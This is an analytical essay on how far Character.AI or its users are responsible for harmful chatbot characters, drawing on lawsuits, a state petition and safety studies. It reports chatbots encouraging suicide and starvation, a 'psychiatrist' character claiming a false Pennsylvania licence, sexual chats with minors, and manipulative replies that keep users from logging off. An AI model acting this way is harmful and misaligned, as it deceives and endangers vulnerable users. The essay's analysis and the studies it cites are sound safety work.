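Character.AI has deleted characters after outsiders objected. In October 2024 it took down a character that imitated Jennifer Ann Crecente, a teenager murdered in 2006, after her family complained. Its rules already prohibited impersonation "of any kind". A year later it removed Disney's characters, including Elsa and Darth Vader, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

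These removals show that the company controls which characters stay on its service. It can find a character, delete it without the creator's agreement and block its name so that other users cannot easily make it again. It therefore can't plausibly claim that it has no control over user-written characters. If it knows that a character is harmful and keeps it available, that is the company's own choice.

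However, a company can control characters without having written them, just as websites that host users' videos and posts remove material on notice without having created it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, gives these sites a reason to do so. A site that stores users' material can avoid paying copyright damages if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing infringing material when the owner notifies it. The company's reply to Disney, which emphasized rights holders and prompt removal, is what one would expect from a host.

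Besides objecting on copyright grounds, Disney's letter called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children", as the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint records. Unlike deleting a stolen video, which removes the offending scenes, deleting Elsa's name and definition leaves in place the model that wrote her replies. People can no longer chat with that Elsa, but if a user makes an ice princess with another name, the same model will play her. Removal therefore solved Disney's copyright problem much more completely than the safety problem.

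In November 2025, Character.AI went further than deleting characters and ended open-ended chat for under-18s, its strongest measure for minors. It had already stopped them from publishing their own characters. They could still make videos and stories with characters, but could no longer have open-ended chats even with those its staff had reviewed. This suggests that the company saw a risk in open-ended chat that vetting the characters could not remove. It may also have chosen this change because it was the simplest for regulators to understand, so the decision is not an admission about what caused the harm.

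### Who owns a character, and who answers for it?

Character.AI's terms of service say that users own the characters they make, but they leave most of the practical control with the company. Terms.Law (2026), an automated review by a legal website, quotes a version dated 27 August 2025. Under that version, a person who makes a character owns "all rights in that Character" as far as the company is concerned. In return, the company gets a permanent, irrevocable and transferable licence to use the character and its chats "for any purpose", even after the creator closes the account.

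According to Terms.Law, the privacy policy also allows the company to keep a popular public character active after its creator deletes their account. A creator who regrets making a character may therefore be unable to withdraw it, while the company can close the creator's account at its sole discretion and without notice.

The terms separately disclaim the company's liability for characters that third parties create and for anything that characters say, and they place the risk on the user, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives and monitors companies' terms. Under another clause, users release and indemnify the company, meaning that they give up claims against it and agree to cover certain losses. This clause extends to "injury (including death)" connected with their use of the service (ConductAtlas, 2026). According to Terms.Law, the terms also cap the company's liability at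 $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater.

The disclaimer for what characters say would protect the company just as much if an employee had written them, so it isn't evidence that users are the authors. It shows who the company wants to bear the loss. It is uncertain whether courts would enforce these clauses, particularly against a child, and the terms may have been different when Setzer opened his account in 2023.

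ConductAtlas explains that, under the terms, users also own what characters say to them. Yet Garcia has described the company claiming Setzer's last messages as a trade secret. These positions are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because a user can own the text of a chat while the company claims that its records of the chat are confidential. Still, if a character's words belong to the user, the company needs a better reason than ownership to keep them from Setzer's mother.

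The proposed sale contract in Character.AI's bankruptcy listed user-created characters and chat content as assets, along with the AI models and their weights, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform, subject to court approval, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that adults' accounts, characters and chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using them, and that the accounts of under-18s would not be transferred.

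A transferable licence means users can keep ownership of their characters after such a sale. The buyer can run those characters on the models it has bought, and later change the models, without asking the users who wrote them.

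## How much of a character's behaviour comes from its written description?

If users really create the characters, rewriting a creator's text should change a character's behaviour a lot, and replacing the model should change it much less. A swap test checks this by changing one contributor to the behaviour while holding the others fixed. Outsiders can rarely run a clean swap test on Character.AI because they cannot see hidden definitions or the company's instructions. But court filings, press investigations and academic studies contain several partial swaps. The best of them suggests that the text strongly affects what kind of harm a character does but has much less effect on whether it does any.

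### How to read a swap test

Suppose a researcher writes two definitions for Orla, the lighthouse keeper. In one, she is gruff and likes ships. In the other, she is in love with her visitor and can't bear to let him leave. The researcher runs both versions on two models, sends each combination the same 100 messages from a lonely teenager and counts the harmful replies. The numbers in this table are invented.

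| Invented harm rates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gruff Orla | 4% | 20% |
| Possessive Orla | 10% | 60% |

Changing the definition from gruff to possessive (down each column) adds 6 percentage points on model A and 40 on model B. Changing the model from A to B (across each row) adds 16 points for gruff Orla and 50 for possessive Orla.

If the two effects simply added up, possessive Orla on model B would have a harm rate of 4 + 6 + 16 = 26 per cent. The rate in the table is 60 per cent. The extra 34 percentage points are what statisticians call an interaction, because they appear only when the possessive definition is combined with model B. Neither the creator nor the company is solely responsible for them, since taking away either the text or the model removes them.

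A lawyer for the company could truthfully say that the creator's definition tripled the harm on model B, from 20 to 60 per cent, while a lawyer for the family could truthfully say that choosing model B multiplied it by six, from 10 to 60. There is therefore no single correct figure for the definition's share of the harm. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages each contributor's effect over the orders in which one could add them. Of the 56-point rise, from 4 to 60 per cent, it assigns (6 + 40) / 2 = 23 points to the definition and (16 + 50) / 2 = 33 to the model. This splits equally the 34 points that arise only when the definition and model B are combined, and no experiment can justify that split because it is a decision about fairness.

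How much worse the possessive text is on model B than on model A also depends on the scale. The text multiplies the harm by similar ratios, 2.5 on A and 3 on B, but it adds far more harmful replies that reach a teenager on B.

Real tests are harder to run than this one. A single reply from each version proves very little, since the same context can produce many replies. The user's messages are also hard to hold fixed, because people react to what a character says. A researcher can send the same script to every character, but the conversation soon stops making sense. Alternatively, a researcher can give a simulated user fixed instructions and let its wording vary.

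### What Emilie's creator wrote and what the model added

The Emilie chat allows a line-by-line comparison between the creator's public text and the chatbot's replies. It isn't a swap test, because it involves only one definition and one model. The Pennsylvania Department of State describes the chat in its petition, and that account remains an allegation.

An investigator for the department made a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose Emilie, which had logged about 45,500 interactions with users by 17 April 2026. He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him to see if medication might help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

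The character then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the UK. When the investigator asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said she was, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave the false licence number.

The public description ("Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient.") accounts for quite a lot of Emilie's behaviour. It makes her a doctor, puts the user in her care and gives her reason to talk about symptoms and assessments. The investigator supplied the symptoms and brought up medication and the Pennsylvania licence. He did not mention London, seven years, Philadelphia or any number, and none of these appears in the public description.

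Some of these additions are ones any novelist would make, since a psychiatrist must have studied somewhere. But the role did not require the false claim to hold a Pennsylvania licence. A psychiatrist who trained in London and registered in the UK would usually not have one, so "no" would have been a natural answer in character. The model may have followed the suggestion in the question, a tendency that post-training can strengthen or weaken.

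Emilie's hidden definition, if she has one, may have contained more. Her creator could have written that she holds licences in every American state, or included sample dialogue in which she recites her credentials. The creator would then be much more responsible for the answer about Pennsylvania. A creator is less likely to have typed out a Pennsylvania licence number in advance, so the number is the part most likely to have come from the model.

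The investigator was looking for a violation and asked leading questions, but a real patient might well ask them too. A bigger weakness is that the petition describes only one conversation. The company could ask Emilie the licence question a few hundred times and count how often she claims to hold one. It could then repeat the test with the description deleted, with a line added saying that she is a fictional doctor with no licence, and with the original text on a different model. The results would support the company if the false claims vanished without the description, and Pennsylvania if they vanished on another model with the description intact. Both could happen, as with the 34 shared points in the invented table.

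### Characters written around suicide

The authorship defence is strongest where the creator's text is about the harm. About a week after Setzer's mother sued, Dupré reported for Futurism on characters whose profiles dealt openly with suicide (*After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*). One imitated Osamu Dazai, a character in a manga series. Its profile described a 15-year-old with "a dream of a shared suicide" and suggested that users ask about the dream. In the test chat, it romanticised dying together, in line with its profile.

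The description almost certainly matters here, because the same model would be very unlikely to bring up a shared death if that profile were about a baker. The creator chose the theme and advertised it, but the company still has to explain why its model went along with the theme when the tester claimed to be 15.

Dupré also found characters that did the opposite of what their profiles promised. The profile for "Conforto", which had more than 15,200 chats, described it as specialising in mental health support and skilled in suicide prevention. When Dupré expressed explicit suicidal intent, it never suggested telling a loved one or calling a hotline. "Angel to Dead" had a profile about crisis intervention and a suggested prompt about resources for people with suicidal thoughts. When asked for a hotline, the character objected, "You have me, why do you need other humans".

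If written descriptions controlled behaviour, these two should have been among the safest characters on the service. The phrase "skilled in suicide prevention" evidently did not make the model act as a crisis counsellor would. It may instead have led the model to produce a story about a devoted rescuer who wants to be needed.

A public profile is only part of what the creator wrote, though, and the rest can contradict it. "ANGST Scaramouche", from a video game, had 1.5 million chats and a profile that offered empathy to people struggling with depression. Its first message placed the user in a suicide scene. That message was probably the greeting, so the creator seems to have written both it and the profile. The angel's possessiveness may likewise have been in a definition that Dupré could not read.

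The therapist character that in September 2023 advised Setzer to contact a hotline had much the same role as Conforto, which did not give that advice. The two chats took place a year apart, with different users and probably different models, so comparing them cannot establish which contributor caused the difference. They do show that a character in a helper's role may or may not recommend a hotline.

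Dupré's investigation also provided an unplanned test of changing one part of the company's own system, the suicide-hotline pop-up. In 16 test chats with characters that promised support, the pop-up appeared three times, and only two specific phrases triggered it. After Dupré sent questions to the company, more phrases began to trigger it, while the profiles stayed online. Users in danger therefore became more likely to see a hotline number without any creator changing a character's description.

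Dupré searched specifically for suicide-themed characters, so the findings don't show how common they are. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), based on a crawl of a large part of the public catalogue, concluded that the significant majority of the site appears to be relatively harmless fan fiction. Ordinary fan-fiction characters are therefore a more important test of the authorship defence than suicide-themed ones.

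### "Hero" and the Texas chats

Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old who died in November 2023, was closest to "Hero", a character from the game *Omori*. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2025. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's summary of their allegations, Juliana called herself Kintoru, which the characters shortened to "Kin", and Hero told her how much it loved her. Two other characters, Kaeya and Cyno, allegedly had sexual conversations with her, and Cyno described violent and abusive acts. Around October 2023, she told Hero that she was planning to write a suicide letter. When police opened her phone after her death, the app was showing a "romantic" conversation with a character.

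Nothing in Kentucky's summary indicates that the creators of these characters wrote about suicide or abuse. But Hero may not be a neutral character, because *Omori* deals with depression and suicide, and a model trained on text about the game may reproduce some of those themes when given the name. A creator can therefore introduce a dark theme without writing about it or meaning to, by picking a name that the model associates with that theme because of the company's training.

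Several characters behaved in similar ways towards Juliana. If only one had turned sexual, its definition would be the obvious explanation, but because several did, it makes sense to look first at what they had in common, including the company's models and filters. However, they were also all talking to Juliana, who may have led some of them towards romance. Their creators may have written similar definitions too, because fans often write romantic versions of characters they like.

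The company's records could help separate these explanations. If Cyno also turned violent with users who had only asked about the game, Juliana's messages could not be the main cause. If it turned violent only with her, the company's case would be stronger, although she was a child and the model could still have declined. The next step would be to compare Cyno with other characters whose definitions contain no sex or violence.

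The Texas families' suit of December 2024 concerns children identified as J.F. and B.R. Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* covers its most widely reported allegation, that a character suggested killing the parents who brought the suit. Kentucky cites the case among reports of minors who harmed themselves after using the app.

How much the definition explains in such a case depends on who the character was meant to be. If the creator wrote a murderer with a grudge against parents, the definition accounts for most of a line like that, but if the creator wrote a sympathetic friend, more of the explanation lies in the model and the earlier conversation. The allegation alone doesn't show which kind of character it was.

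Lawyers on either side could test the point by building their own characters, since they would know every word of the definition. They might write a friend who never flirts, never encourages violence and always recommends telling an adult, and send it the kind of messages that J.F. or Juliana sent. If the character departed from its definition, the creator's text could not be the source of the harm. If the character followed it, the company would have good evidence that creators can restrain the model. But that would not show how the model behaves when a creator writes nothing about safety, as is presumably the case for most people making a pirate or a film star.

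### The Kentucky transcripts

The public version of Kentucky's January 2026 complaint redacted several chats, which the state dates to 2025. The Attorney General filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, and Horwitz (2026) described its contents for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In one chat, a character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a character encouraged a user who was thinking about self-injury.

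These lines, some of the most alarming in any of the cases, are among the least useful for deciding where the behaviour came from. Reuters reports that the circumstances of the chats "are not clear". Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children, but the filing does not give everyone's age. A cruel reply could come from a character written as a bully, a chat in which the user had asked for insults, a user who regenerated replies until a bad one appeared, or an ordinary character that became cruel without warning. Only the last would be strong evidence against the authorship defence.

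A message that a user sent to the company's help centre in March 2025 is more informative because it describes a change. The user wrote that a character had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves. If the character really had been friendly before, its definition probably doesn't fully explain the change, because the definition stays in the context throughout the chat. The chat history or chance would have to explain it. However, this is one user's account of one chat, and some creators write characters who are meant to change mood.

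The transcripts show that the company's model could produce such replies in 2025 and that its filters did not stop them. To learn how much the creators contributed, one would need the character definitions, the earlier messages and some idea of how many chats the state searched to find these replies.

### What the child-safety groups tested

Advocacy groups have instead posed as children and recorded what characters do. In a study by ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American parents' group, and the campaign group Heat Initiative, adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to characters through accounts set up as children's.

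This design is useful because it tests the product as a child would use it, with the company's restrictions for minors in place, so the company cannot object that the testers used an adult version. The testers changed the character from chat to chat but kept the account's stated age the same. This roughly tests the effect of changing a character's description, but not the effect of changing the model. To show what the child settings achieve, the testers would also need to hold the same conversations on adult accounts.

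The results could be too high because adults who know which harms they are looking for can steer a chat towards them more efficiently than most children would, and may pick characters that look likely to give harmful replies. The number of harmful replies per hour therefore can't be turned into a rate for the average 13-year-old. The results could also be too low, because fifty hours spread over many characters leaves little time with each, whereas Setzer talked to Daenerys for months.

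Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion products, which the non-profit carried out with experts from Stanford School of Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. It concluded that these products pose unacceptable risks to under-18s. The products differ in their models, company instructions and characters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. But if products with different characters share a problem, the people who wrote particular Character.AI characters are not a very good explanation for it.

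Common Sense Media's review of Character.AI reported that, in its tests, the service lacked the social understanding to judge when to encourage users and when to disagree with them. This seems more like a property of the model than of a character's definition, since few creators would write instructions about when to disagree. Kentucky quotes another passage from the review, which singles out voice mode as the place where teenagers can easily reach explicit sexual role-play. This comes close to a controlled comparison, because a character keeps the same definition whether the user types or talks. If the same characters were more explicit in voice calls, the difference must have come from how the company handled the two modes.

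### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

Academic tests are less realistic but give numerical results. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 services, including Character.AI. The questions came from SALAD-Bench, an existing safety test covering 16 kinds of harm, from adult content to fraud.

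On each service they took the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing. They divided the questions at random, 50 to each character, and opened a new chat for each question. A separate program rated every answer for safety. They also put the questions to ten general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, without any character.

On average, the character services gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for the general-purpose models. Rates for individual character services ranged from just under 39 per cent to about 80 per cent, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25 per cent. These averages cover many companies, so they cannot be used as Character.AI's own rate.

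The gap is large, but a character on one of these services differs from GPT-4o in both its underlying model and its added definition. The services may have trained their models to be less restrained, or playing any role may loosen a model's limits. Wei and colleagues discuss both possibilities, but their comparison cannot separate them because it did not test the same model with and without a character.

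Their comparison of characters within a single service comes closer to isolating the effect of the written description, because the creator's text changes while the company's technology stays roughly the same. If the text made no difference, all the characters on a service would have the same underlying rate and their scores would differ only by chance. With 50 questions and a true rate of 65 per cent, chance alone would give a character's score a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50), or nearly 7 percentage points. On all 16 services, the scores varied in a way that this kind of chance variation could not explain.

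The creator's text does affect how a character behaves. Characters whose occupation was villain, sex worker or member of a criminal group scored on average more than 15 points above the rate for their service, while child characters scored about 10 points below it. Wei and colleagues also trained a program to identify the less safe characters by their features. Its F1 score, which measures how well it finds unsafe characters while avoiding false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. The predictions would not be this good if a character's definition had no effect on its behaviour.

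These are correlations, and villain characters differ from schoolteacher characters in other ways besides occupation. Creators who write villains probably also write more violence and adult material, and some services run adult characters in a separate mode. The effect may therefore partly come from this other text or from the company's settings for that mode.

Several features of the test probably raise the absolute rates of unsafe answers. It used deliberately difficult versions of the questions. It also used two answers to each question and judged them together, which avoids cut-off replies but gives a character two chances to fail. The rating program can also mark a villain's answer as unsafe when a reader would take it as fiction. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 services, by up to 10 points, so a tester who works down the most-used list will tend to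 find more harm, though that list also reflects where people spend their time.

The questions were single requests, often for help with something illegal or dishonest, whereas Setzer and Juliana had long emotional conversations. A character that refuses to explain how to commit fraud may still beg a child not to leave.

### Neutral characters, bullies and best friends

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) is closer to those cases because it focuses on companionship. It mainly examined the companion app Replika, then repeated the procedure on Character.AI with nine simulated users and 25 scenarios. Character.AI's catalogue included characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which could have inflated the harm rate, so Juneja and Lomidze picked two popular characters they considered neutral, "Boyfriend"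 and "Arranged Girlfriend".

Of 1,586 exchanges, 35.7 per cent contained a harmful reply. The largest groups of replies were emotionally neutral (46.9 per cent) and caring (15.1 per cent). This fills in one cell of the invented table, the harm rate for a mild definition on Character.AI's technology. The rate is high for characters without an openly toxic theme, and it is hard to blame on a creator's cruelty. But neither character is as plain as gruff Orla, because both are romantic partners and an arranged relationship already involves some tension.

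Liao, Lim and colleagues came closer to a real swap test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). They ran three Character.AI characters, a "Best Friend", a "Therapist" and a "Bully Cheerleader", on the same model, PipQueak 2, which was the service's default. Another language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each simulated person had ten 20-turn conversations with each character while having suicidal thoughts but no plan, and ten more while making a plan, for a total of 120 conversations per character.

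A third language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, agreeing that life is hopeless or taking the place of professional care. It could flag a single reply for several of these.

| Character on PipQueak 2 | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags, thoughts only | Average flags, planning | Average flags for shaming, thoughts only |
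|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Friend | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 | 0.02 |
| Therapist | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 | 0.95 |
| Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 | 4.60 |

The last column shows how strongly a definition can affect a character's behaviour. When users had suicidal thoughts, the bully shamed them between four and five times per conversation, while the best friend almost never did. Those flags alone would suggest that the creator's text decides everything.

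In the other columns, however, the best friend was about as harmful overall as the bully, and it received slightly more flags in the planning conversations. It caused harm by being agreeable, for example by accepting the user's reasons for wanting to die and treating the plan as understandable. The definition changed how each character caused harm, but the total was high for all three.

The first column may exaggerate how alike the characters are, because nearly every conversation passes the threshold of five flags, which leaves little room for differences to appear. The sample is also small, with three characters that Liao and colleagues chose to represent a kind, a hostile and a pseudo-clinical type. The hidden text in these characters' descriptions could have contained almost anything.

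The same simulated people also talked to other chatbots. The share of conversations with five or more flags was 10.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7 for GPT-5.5, 35.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.7 for Replika and 82.5 for Grok 4.3. The 7.5-point spread among the three Character.AI characters looks small beside this range. Grok ran in its default mode, without a user-written character, and still did nearly as badly as the bully, so a chatbot can have a high harm rate without one.

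Referrals to outside help show a similar divide. Together, the three characters and Replika pointed users to crisis help in 5.4 per cent of the conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9 per cent of those about plans. The four general-purpose chatbots did so in 82.9 and 96.7 per cent.

The exact numbers warrant caution. GPT-5.4 may have flagged GPT-5.5, from the same developer, less readily than rival models. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the nine behaviours separately from GPT-5.4's flags, and only four agreed with the definition of replacing professional care. That behaviour accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the three characters' flags in the planning conversations. The simulated people also spoke in a Singaporean style that some models may handle worse than others.

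The main limitation is that Liao and colleagues changed the definition on one model but did not give the same definitions to the other chatbots. Switching from Best Friend to Claude Sonnet 5 therefore removes the character, replaces the model and changes the company's instructions and filters all at once. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot determine from their data whether the failures come from training, system prompts or product design.

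The missing test is to give Best Friend's text to Claude Sonnet 5 and run the 120 conversations again. If the share of conversations with five or more flags rose from 10 per cent to about 85, a friendly-looking definition would be enough to undo the limits of a fairly careful model, and the authorship defence would be much stronger. If the share stayed near 10 per cent, most of the difference would come from the parts that Character.AI controls.

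## What do memory and romantic design add to what users write?

Even if a creator never edits Orla's definition, her replies to a particular sailor can change a great deal within a week, because the model's context also includes their conversation. Character.AI's software selects which parts of that conversation the model receives again, and the company's training affects how readily the model turns them into romance.

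### What the software keeps

The basic form of memory is the running chat history. When it no longer fits in the model's context, the model loses some of the text. *Context Length*, an explainer from the London School of Economics, gives the example of a model that has room for 2,000 words and starts with 500 words of instructions. Once the chat reaches 2,100 words, the model has lost the first 100 words of its instructions.

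Character.AI's software avoids this by cutting old messages and keeping the instructions and the definition. But it may still cut some of what the creator wrote. The company published a sample template on PyPI, a public library of software, with a setting that lets the software cut sample dialogue but none that lets it cut the instructions. If the live template works the same way, a long chat could push out the ten lines of dialogue that made Orla sound gruff and leave only the statement that she is gruff.

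According to Groeneveld, the software also removes text from the chat in large blocks, then keeps the same cut-off point for several messages so that it can reuse stored calculations. As a result, it often discards more than it needs to. The sample settings allow 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and remove them in steps of 4,000, or roughly 3,000 words. The limit in the live service may have been much lower, especially in 2023.

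Other features, such as pinned messages, save selected information for longer. Groeneveld's post, whose sample code names a model from July 2024, already lists pinned memories. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*, which relays a May 2025 company announcement, mentions pins and automatic memories for paying subscribers as earlier improvements. The new feature, Chat Memories, gave all users a text field for facts about the character or the user persona, though the company did not guarantee that the model would recall them. Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Adds Chat Memories*, a post on an unofficial blog, gives the limit as 400 characters, or about 70 words.

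Later tools include Story Memory, which carries pinned messages into future chats, and Facts, which automatically records details such as a character's history and relationships. Blockchain.News reports that users can correct these entries and that subscribers get twice as many pins. Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update* (2026) dates the announcement of memory upgrades to 14 April 2026.

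According to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, Character.AI launched a paid subscription in May 2023 that includes "expanded memory". The complaint does not specify how much memory this adds or whether subscribers had it at launch.

| Feature | What it keeps | Documented date | Available to Setzer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running chat history | Recent messages, until space runs out | From launch in 2022 | Yes |
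| Paid extra memory | Unclear; the company calls it "expanded" | Subscription from May 2023 | Possibly, once he subscribed |
| Pinned messages | Messages the user selects | Before May 2025 | Unknown |
| Automatic memories | Details the software selects, for subscribers | Before May 2025 | Unknown |
| Chat memories | About 400 characters of the user's own text | May 2025 | No |
| Story Memory and Facts | Pins across chats; automatic notes on characters | April 2026 | No |

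Setzer died in February 2024, so the last two rows don't apply to his case. Neither do voice calls, which Character.AI introduced in June 2024. Any extra memory he did have would have kept the romance in the context for longer, but it would also have kept his earlier words about suicide, which would make the character's last reply harder to excuse.

### How a declaration of love feeds back

Suppose Orla's definition contains no romance, and she and the sailor have only discussed the weather. The model might give a tender reply 2 per cent of the time. (All percentages in this example are invented.) The sailor then writes, "I love you, Orla." People in stories often say it back, so the chance that Orla does might rise to 30 per cent.

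If she does, the software adds her answer to the chat history. The sailor's next message is only "The storm is getting worse." An hour earlier, the most likely reply would have been about closing the shutters. Now the chat history describes two people in love, and the chance of a tender reply might be 60 per cent. The model then builds on each tender reply, so the romance can keep growing even if the sailor never mentions love again.

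If Orla refused by telling the sailor that she wanted only his company, that line would also stay in the context and make later refusals more likely. The first answer therefore matters a lot, and a user who dislikes it can swipe for another.

In this example, the user introduced the romance, the model accepted it and the software kept it going. The creator wrote none of it. The company can fairly say that memory is neutral, since it would preserve a friendship or a feud just as well, and that users would dislike an Orla who forgot them every evening. Post-training is less neutral, because it could lower the 30 per cent to 3 or raise it to 90 without any change to her definition.

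### How a disclosure can drop out while the romance stays

Now suppose the context holds only the latest 100 messages. In message 40, the sailor writes that he wants to die. Orla comforts him and they go back to the story. When he sends message 140, the context holds messages 41 to 140, so the model no longer receives message 40.

The romance persists because the two of them keep repeating it. If one of them writes "my love" every few messages, the latest 100 messages will always include it. The user persona may describe the sailor as Orla's husband, and that text stays in place too. The software can therefore retain the romance and lose a danger mentioned only once, even if nobody designed it to favour romance.

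Features that users control can widen the gap between what a chatbot retains about the romance and what it retains about the user's distress. A user with 400 characters of text to fill will probably record a wedding in the roleplay rather than a night when they felt distressed. Automatic memories could help if they stored the user's disclosure of distress, or widen the gap if they stored only the relationship.

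This could explain why a character treats an ambiguous remark as part of a love story, but the logs that could show whether it happened to Setzer are not public. The explanation is less convincing for Juliana Peralta, who reportedly mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times. Even if she spread those messages over many chats, at least some were probably in the model's context when a character replied.

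### Did the romance come from the platform?

Memory can only prolong a romance that has already begun. The evidence that the company's product also starts romances is suggestive, but uneven.

The marketing promised lifelike company more clearly than it promised love. In a post on the website of a16z, a venture-capital firm that invested in Character.AI, the author writes that her chats with an AI life coach had become "the back-and-forth of a meaningful relationship". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) quotes several apps' descriptions of themselves. Replika's is "The AI companion who cares", while Character.AI's is "Millions of user-created Characters and voices", which fits the company's account of itself as a place for other people's creations.

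Training could shape characters more directly. Groeneveld writes that the company continually adjusts its models towards users' preferences and reconstructs real contexts for post-training. If users tend to give affectionate replies more stars than reserved ones, training on those ratings could make every character more affectionate, including Orla, because the characters share weights. This could happen without any employee deciding that Orla should flirt. Neither Groeneveld nor Kentucky documents that ratings had this effect, so it remains a plausible mechanism.

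In voice calls, the company also adds its own instructions to the character. Groeneveld's sample template inserts an instruction to keep answers short when the user is on audio. That instruction is harmless, but it shows one way the explicit role-play that Common Sense Media found in voice mode could come from outside the character's definition.

Some characters did not sound like lovers, yet Mrs. Barnes, a teacher, turned a scene with Setzer sexual, and Hero allegedly told Juliana how much it loved her. This behavior is good evidence against the company only if the characters' hidden definitions did not call for it, and in Hero's case, a friend might also say "I love you."

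### The adults who want romance

A user may want romantic roleplay. An adult can write a character called "Boyfriend", ask it to be devoted and jealous, and enjoy the result without believing it is human. In that case the romance comes from the user, and a model that refused the roleplay would be failing to do what it was made for.

Some chatbot users clearly want romantic roleplay. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users reported reactions resembling grief. Replika is a different app, and this evidence does not show how many Character.AI users want romance or how old they are. But Character.AI's popular characters include romantic partners of various kinds, and some of the people who use them are presumably adults.

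Adult demand is a good reason to let adults have romantic characters, but it does little to explain why a 14-year-old got one. Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 the service relied on whatever birthdate a user entered, so the company could not reliably tell adults from minors. Adult demand also does not explain why a teacher character would become sexual unprompted. A service could still satisfy adults who want romance if it waited for them to request it, or enabled it only for characters whose creators ask for it.

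### How do characters answer a goodbye?

De Freitas and colleagues tested one narrow part of companion design, how an app replies when a user tries to leave. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It chatted casually for four exchanges, then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

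Researchers identified six tactics that chatbots used when users tried to leave: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, implying that the chatbot would suffer, pressing for an answer, ignoring the farewell, and describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
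| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Character.AI's rate was 26.5 per cent, with a margin of about 6 points either way if the replies were independent. The often-quoted average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, a wellness app; including it lowers the average to 31.2 per cent. A language model wrote the goodbyes that the paper's abstract describes as "real farewells".

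Four casual exchanges are too few to build up a long romantic history, so the user's steering and the memory features explain little here. The remaining explanations are the definitions and the company's technology. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that manipulative farewells are part of the apps' default behaviour. Their test does not fully support this for Character.AI, because they chose popular characters at random and did not separate the effect of the definitions. A clingy girlfriend character might beg the user to stay because her creator wrote her that way. But few creators are likely to write instructions about goodbyes, and nearly three-quarters of Character.AI's replies contained no manipulative tactic. Running the same test on plain definitions like Orla's would show how much the model adds.

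The labels are also broad. "You're leaving already?" counts as manipulation, although friends often say it. The line matters more when it comes from a product that earns money when people stay, and such replies do seem to keep them. In a second study, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues had built, then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. A needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") had a smaller effect, at 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

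Curiosity explained the extra time in the first case, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all the manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In another experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to leave the app for good, so it is unclear whether they benefit a company. The study concerns adults in 2025 and cannot establish what the models of 2023 did when Setzer tried to log off.

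### The separate model for under-18s

Character.AI later changed the parts of the system it had built but left users' definitions alone, which is close to a swap test. In October 2024, almost eight months after Setzer died, it announced changes to the models that served minors to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. It also introduced a notification after an hour on the service. According to the company, under-18s still had a separate model in the third quarter of 2025.

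If a user wrote a princess character in 2023 and never edited it, and staff approved it for minors, a 19-year-old and a 17-year-old could now open that same character and get different amounts of romance. The same would be true of every other approved character.

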